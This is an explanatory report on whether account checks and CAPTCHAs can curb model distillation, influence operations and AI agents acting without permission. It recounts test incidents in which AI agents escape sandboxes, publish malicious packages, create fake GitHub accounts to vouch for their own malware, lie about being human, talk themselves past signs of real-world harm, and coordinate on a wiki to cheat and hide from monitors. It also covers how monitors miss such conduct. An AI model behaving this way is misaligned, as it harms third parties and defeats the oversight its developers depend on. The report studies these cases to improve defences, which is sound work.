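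Anthropic says the copying continued. In June, it told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Taiwanese report, 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). In September, it accused seven Chinese companies of copying and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond.

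Individual accounts seem to have been used more heavily in the later campaign. In spring, an account averaged about 26 exchanges a day. At the summer peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly three million exchanges a day, or up to about 860 each. If a $5 account lasts one day at that rate, its price adds only 0.6 cents to each exchange. With a cap of 100 exchanges a day per account, the copier would need about 30,000 accounts to match that volume, but the cap would also interrupt programmers whose coding agents send requests all day.

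Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. That may weaken its moral complaint, but not the evidence about the accounts. Others have made similar accusations. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on large-scale distillation.

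Sign-up checks are a poor defence here because a reseller can pass them and then rent out the access. Even proof that a real person opened each account would not show who was asking the questions. The agencies add that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. They advise AI companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. They also advise companies to share what they find with each other, because a copier blocked by one provider switches to another.

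Looking for repetitive prompts may also become less useful. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek later sent their own customers' live conversations through Claude and trained on the replies. Because real people wrote these prompts, they would look much like ordinary use, and Anthropic would have to rely more on payments, network addresses and timing.

The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, to make them less useful for training. As with decoy pages, an honest customer wrongly suspected of copying might never find out that the answers were altered.

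Even if AI companies could verify every customer's identity perfectly, they would still have to decide which customers to refuse. According to the Taiwanese report, OpenAI and Google confirmed that they lawfully sell AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies, including Alibaba. Anthropic does not sell to such subsidiaries.

### Influence accounts and stolen accounts

An influence operation uses false identities to spread a message or make an opinion seem popular. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations among seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible for the misuse included state propaganda institutions. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so the report is evidence that such misuse happens but not of how common it is.

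Westwood's experiments suggest what coordinated AI personas could do. Without special instructions, 86.3% of the personas named China as America's main military rival. After Westwood added one sentence telling them never to answer negatively about China, only 11.7% named it. Instructions to favour one political party changed the personas' answers about candidates but not the party they said they belonged to, so their stated party did not reveal the manipulation. The program also gave correct English answers when its prompt was in Russian, Mandarin or Korean.

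Those tests covered single survey sessions. The larger fear is that thousands of AI personas will befriend people on social networks and argue with them for months, but this is still a forecast. A persona on a social network has to stay consistent for much longer than one in a survey, and the platform can monitor how its accounts behave as a group. Tchernichovski and Jacoby suggest looking for unusual similarity across a group, because many agents are near-copies of one another. Giving each agent a different persona would weaken that signal. Westwood's personas, for example, gave varied answers to open questions, and those with less education made more spelling mistakes.

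Criminals and spies can also avoid sign-up checks by stealing accounts. Anthropic describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used AI at every stage of its work. The group took over WhatsApp accounts by linking them to automated browsers it controlled, then turned off read receipts so that victims would not notice while it copied their conversations. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. A stolen account has a real phone number and history, so closing it also harms the victim.

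Attackers also steal access to AI services. People whom Anthropic linked to the crime group ShinyHunters stole several companies' API keys, the codes that let software use an AI service, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In the ban-and-return model, d was about 21 days, and P was the cost of the theft instead of the price of an account.

### Where agents lower the binding cost

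Much of this abuse did not need AI agents. Leib Litman, a co-founder of the survey company CloudResearch, and his colleagues investigated suspicious Mechanical Turk respondents between 2018 and 2023. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, published by the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the apparent bots were mostly people in India. 96% of them used the Indian word when shown pictures of things with different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant. The researchers confirmed by video call that respondents were real people, and found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk accounts for sale.

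Abuse does not necessarily grow as agents become more capable. People were already solving CAPTCHAs for pay and selling phone-verified accounts before capable agents existed. The companies accused of copying Claude got their accounts from resellers, and sending questions to a model in bulk takes only a script.

But the Indian respondents' English exposed them, and an AI model can write American English for anyone. Agents make the most difference where a lack of time, fluency or skill had kept people from doing more.

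| Misuse | Main cost without agents | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding an open survey with plausible answers | Time spent on each form | Removes most of the cost |
| Fraud on a well-run survey panel | Getting and keeping accounts | Small, as long as a convincing disguise costs more than the pay |
| Copying an AI model | Accounts and usage fees | Small, because scripts already do the work |
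| Running influence accounts | Writing in character and in the right language | Potentially large, if accounts last long enough |
| Breaking into other people's accounts | Skilled labour | Large in the cases Anthropic describes |

The break-ins are the best-documented example of AI agents having a large effect. After breaching a software company, a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic judges that campaigns like those it describes would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

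Survey fraud is somewhat harder when AI models refuse to take part. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes 270 attempts to have commercial agents fill in surveys. Some agents refused on ethical grounds. Perplexity's agent completed a survey in seven of 30 attempts, and each time it chose the answer that it could not guarantee it would not use AI. But these safeguards are easy to get around. Seven of the nine other models that Westwood tested claimed to be human when the prompt gave them a human persona, and anyone can run a small open model on their own computer.

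A platform can also make accounts more expensive. In the earlier example, an agent with a daily profit of $1.90 needed a $5 account to last three days. If a new account cost $50, it would have to last 27 days, slightly longer than the hired worker needed a $5 account to last. Users would have to pay the $50 again each time they were banned. Honest users would pay it only once, but many could not afford it.

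## Account checks as an obstacle to AI agents acting without permission

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents opened accounts that nobody had asked them to open, usually while trying to finish a difficult test. The price of an account matters less to such an agent than to a spammer, because it isn't trying to make a profit, but a check it cannot pass can still stop it. That gives account checks a possible second use, as a barrier around agents that act outside their permission. The argument for relying on them has three premises:

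1. An agent acting outside its permission needs accounts, money or computing power.
2. Account checks control access to these things.
3. The checks slow the agent down and leave traces, so people have time to notice and stop it.

### The GPT-4 test and RepliBench

In 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. In one exercise, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA and messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

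Researchers were closely involved in this episode, though it is often retold as an AI outwitting a human by itself. GPT-4 could not use a browser, so a person carried out the steps it proposed. ARC concluded that the model was ineffective at acquiring resources and replicating on its own. Hiring a worker also takes an account and money, so an agent with neither would have faced another check before it could hire anyone.

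The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, studied the same abilities more systematically in *RepliBench* (2025). The benchmark divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights, installing the copy on new computers and keeping it running. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. In 15 of those families, the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Models could rent cloud computers but struggled with "know your customer" checks, in which a company verifies a customer's identity. This was good evidence for the second premise, at least for the models of early 2025.

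AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, put overall success on its self-replication tests at about 5% for models from 2023 and 60% for the best models of 2025. AISI still considered replication unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The tests used simplified environments and predate Claude Mythos 5, which has since dealt with real sign-up forms.

### How Mythos 5 got onto PyPI

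The test that led Mythos 5 to those forms was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve secret information. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Mythos 5 read that a user at the fictional target company would regularly install a Python package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public index where most Python programmers get their software. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name.

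Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an AI agent that needed a PyPI account. The account required an email address, email providers required a phone number, and a phone number cost money. The company's fuller assessment in September shows how effective each obstacle was.

| Obstacle | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHAs at PyPI | The model eventually passed them | Long delay |
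| Phone number for an email account | The model never obtained one | Held, but the model found another route |
| Payment for a phone number | Every attempt to find money failed | Held |
| Email address for PyPI | A free disposable provider supplied one, and PyPI had not blocked its domain | Failed |
| PyPI's security checks on packages | PyPI removed the package within about an hour | Limited the attack, but only after 15 systems had installed it |

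The phone and payment checks worked as the argument predicts, but they made no difference because the agent needed only one email provider that didn't use them. If 5% of providers would let an agent in and it tries 50 independent ones, it has a 92% chance of finding at least one that lets it in. PyPI could have closed this route by blocking one more domain, but new disposable addresses are easy to set up.

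Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that pages 45 to 140 of the 1,022-page transcript describe the model's work on a program to solve the CAPTCHAs. After passing one, the model couldn't confirm the account because it had no email address. It met the CAPTCHA again when it tried to log back in, and spent about 150 pages finding out that its answers were arriving too late. The passages TechCrunch mentions total roughly 270 pages, just over a quarter of the transcript.

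Colin Fraser's estimate that CAPTCHAs took up 95% of the text therefore looks high, unless it includes the search for an email address and a phone number. Anthropic's timeline also shows that nearly a quarter of the model's 1,881 actions came after it published the package.

Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to look for malware. The most serious known harm occurred when one company's scanner leaked its login credentials and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database.

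PyPI removed the package, but Mythos 5 was preparing another malicious one when its session timed out. Anthropic credits PyPI's security systems with removing the first package. A story in the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, linked in *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026), credits a man from Vienna with stopping the software. Both could be right if he reported the package and PyPI's systems then acted on the report.

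### Agents that needed no account

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic describes a model registering an account in only one of them, the Mythos 5 case.

In the other three, the models used access that somebody had failed to protect:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, and downloaded its users' data.
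- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application with well-known techniques.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's machine and found a file containing an administrator's password.

A CAPTCHA on a sign-up form would not have affected any of these attacks. The first premise fails here because an agent that can break into an existing account doesn't need to create a new one.

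In a similar incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, several of its models first used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment. They then reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

None of these agents had to find computing power either, because they already ran on computers that their developer or its partners had paid for. An agent trying to copy itself elsewhere would need a new machine, and cloud companies ask for payment and sometimes identification. The first premise is therefore much stronger for self-replication than for a single attack.

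The second premise is even weaker for user-directed agents. If such an agent exceeds its instructions while using its user's own accounts, the user has already passed the account checks for it.

### GitHub and the invented reviewers

AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July 2026. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise by seven models, with internet access deliberately switched on and some of the developers' safety filters switched off. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across ten of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI stresses that the test conditions did not reflect ordinary use of its models.

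In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. It mistook the project for one connected to the exercise. The Record reports that the agent created multiple GitHub accounts and used anonymity tools to get past the site's bot detection. The containment argument depends on checks like these to stop an agent, and GitHub's checks failed to do so.

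The agent then used the accounts to make its code look trustworthy. Diagrams from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), show that after a member of the public warned that the code contained malware, the first account denied it. A second account, posing as another person, wrote that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and the first thanked it for the "independent verification". The agent had planned to post the endorsement a few minutes after the denial so that the two would not look coordinated.

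This was a small Sybil attack. A limit of one account per person would have made the attack harder, although the agent could still have tried to deceive the project's maintainer with one account. The agent also sent emails under invented names. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI noted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier in those cases would reliably stop a more capable agent.

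Accounts can also outlast the run that created them. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Later agents may therefore avoid a check that delayed the first one for hours.

However, the incident is the best support for the third premise. The agent used an anonymity network to get around some of GitHub's restrictions, and on 28 July that traffic set off an alert in AISI's general security monitoring. The restrictions had therefore led to behaviour that AISI could detect, even though it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI stopped every run within about an hour, but the agent had already submitted the malicious code.

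### A wiki with almost no visitors

The second premise also fails when a site has little protection. From May 2026, OpenAI agents working on timed web searches found that they could post to DSEwiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that, like Wikipedia, accepted edits from the community. OpenAI had intended the agents to be able to read the internet but not write to it, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026).

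Fortune (2026) reports that the agents used it for about two months as a message board to share tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) later reported that the agents had used more than ten other websites for unauthorised communication, though this did not amount to hacking.

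The agents left plenty of traces. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents averaged more than 250 posts a day for two months. Even a simple cap on daily edits across the whole wiki would have stopped most of them, and the administrator could have found out on the first day through an automatic alert.

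Outside researchers published the story in September, and OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Traces helped the researchers reconstruct what happened but did not stop the activity early.

### When delay gives people time

Mythos 5 committed to its plan at about action 70 and published the package on PyPI at about action 1,400, so getting onto PyPI took around 70% of the run. Anthropic says the runs in its four incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours. If actions took similar amounts of time, the delay was roughly 7 to 24 hours.

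Whether that is long enough depends on who is watching. Suppose a monitor is equally likely to notice the agent at any moment, and takes m hours to do so on average. The chance that it notices within a delay of T hours is:

1 − e^(−T/m)

| Average time to notice | Chance of noticing within 12 hours |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | over 99.9% |
| 12 hours | 63% |
| 1 week | 7% |

In the PyPI case, the CAPTCHAs gave Anthropic hours to intervene, but nobody did, and Anthropic had no live monitor in place. It began looking for such incidents on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of the month had not detected the activity.

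A monitor can also misclassify actions in a transcript it checks. When Anthropic later ran one of its offline monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of actions, because the model's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic reports that its newer live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch this behaviour.

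Even without monitoring, delay helps when a session has a time limit. The hours Mythos 5 spent on CAPTCHAs left it less time to attack anyone. If registering had taken 100 actions instead of about 1,300, the model could have used the rest of the session to publish more packages or explore the security company's systems.

But a long struggle with sign-up forms may also make a model less cautious. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to the plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250, when the model was trying one email provider after another, and to near zero when it published the package. With only one transcript, it is unclear whether the obstacles caused the decline.

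A related experiment gives this possibility some support. Anthropic replayed points in the run with an added reminder to stay within the exercise. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came between the reminder and its next action. By the time an agent has spent a thousand actions on an obstacle, its original instructions are much further back.

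### A check as a warning

An account check can also give an agent evidence about whether it is on the real internet. At action 81, Mythos 5 noted that the bot protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay. It then convinced itself to set the concern aside and continued. Anthropic at first largely accepted the model's statements about a simulation, but in September it concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a biased way.

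A plainer warning worked much better. When Anthropic replayed the run and added a line saying that the server was a live host on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. This suggests a simple measure for sign-up pages, which is to tell AI agents that the service is real and that registering without permission is forbidden. Nobody appears to have tested such a notice on a real site, and attackers could instruct their agents to ignore it.

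The GitHub incident is also a reason for doubt. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model continued its attack even after someone told it that its targets were real. That warning came when the attack was already under way, whereas in the replays it came before the model had uploaded anything.

### What developers ask of agents at a CAPTCHA

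A developer can train an agent to refuse a CAPTCHA, hand it to the user or solve it. Published policies have mostly favoured involving the user. When OpenAI launched its browsing agent Operator in January 2025, it wrote that the agent was trained to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also pauses at a login page or CAPTCHA and asks the user to deal with it, according to Anthropic's instructions for using it with Chrome.

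Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, released in October 2025, used a CAPTCHA as its example of a step that requires the user's confirmation. Google forbade developers to bypass requests for confirmation, and let them instruct the model to refuse such steps.

In July 2025, a Reddit user posted screenshots of OpenAI's new ChatGPT agent ticking a Cloudflare box labelled "Verify you are human". In its running commentary, the agent described the click as necessary to prove that it was not a bot. It did not have to solve a puzzle, evidently because Cloudflare's passive detection had found nothing suspicious enough to require one. The episode is better evidence about that detector, and about the agent's willingness to make a false declaration, than about the agent's skill at solving puzzles.

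Refusing to solve a CAPTCHA best respects the site's wishes but makes agents much less useful, including to disabled people who cannot solve the puzzle themselves. Solving it is convenient for the user but defeats the CAPTCHA's purpose. Handing it to the user is a reasonable compromise, since a person who has to solve a CAPTCHA on an unfamiliar sign-up page may ask why the agent is there. But the person may also solve it without thinking, and the agent can then act on the site unsupervised.

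Handing every CAPTCHA over to a person helps with containment because somebody must then approve what the agent is doing before it can continue. This works only if somebody is there. Mythos 5 was working alone in a test and could continue only by dealing with the CAPTCHA on its own.

Giving an agent a way to stop may therefore matter as much as telling it what not to do. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added command for ending the task without penalty if the test environment had failed. In every replay, the model used the command within four turns of finding that its target had gone offline. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times in its original run, but the command for doing so did not work. Neither experiment involved a CAPTCHA, but an agent stuck at a sign-up form is in much the same position.

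These policies also don't stop an agent whose operator wants it to proceed. Someone running an open model can remove the instruction to pause or connect the agent to a paid solving service.

### The danger of relying on delay

A developer has better ways to contain its own agents than another site's account checks. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if it had isolated the test environments from the internet as intended. The filters on its publicly released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it tested them on. A developer that counts on PyPI's CAPTCHA is relying on a defence that another organisation built against spam and pays for.

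Account checks are more valuable when the developer's own controls are missing. If somebody steals a model or runs an open one without safeguards, no AI company can monitor it or switch it off, but websites can still refuse it an account. The checks also don't require knowing what the model intends. For these reasons, account checks are worth keeping as a last layer of defence, particularly at companies that rent out computing power, where a refusal could prevent an agent from copying itself.

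Sites would get more from account checks if they concentrated on what happens after sign-up. PyPI limited the damage by removing the package within about an hour, and the GitHub maintainer limited it by reading the code. Both defences would have worked as well against an agent that passed every account check on the first attempt. A package index could also hold new accounts' uploads for a day before anyone can install them, although this would inconvenience honest programmers and delay urgent fixes.

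Newer models behave better in some respects. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting malicious code, in 82% of 150 simulated runs based on these incidents. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%, and Claude Opus 5 in 31%. Anthropic warns that the test is designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. But a third is still far too high for a developer to assume that an agent will stop at a sign-up form on its own.

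The delay will probably shrink as models get faster at completing the forms. Mythos 5 took about 1,300 actions to get its package onto PyPI, and it lost much of that time to a mistake about how quickly it had to answer. If that took 12 hours, a model that needed only 100 actions at the same pace would finish in about 55 minutes. A monitor that takes 12 hours on average to detect an agent would then have only a 7% chance of catching it before it finished, down from 63%. To restore the 63% chance, the monitor would have to detect the agent in about 55 minutes on average.
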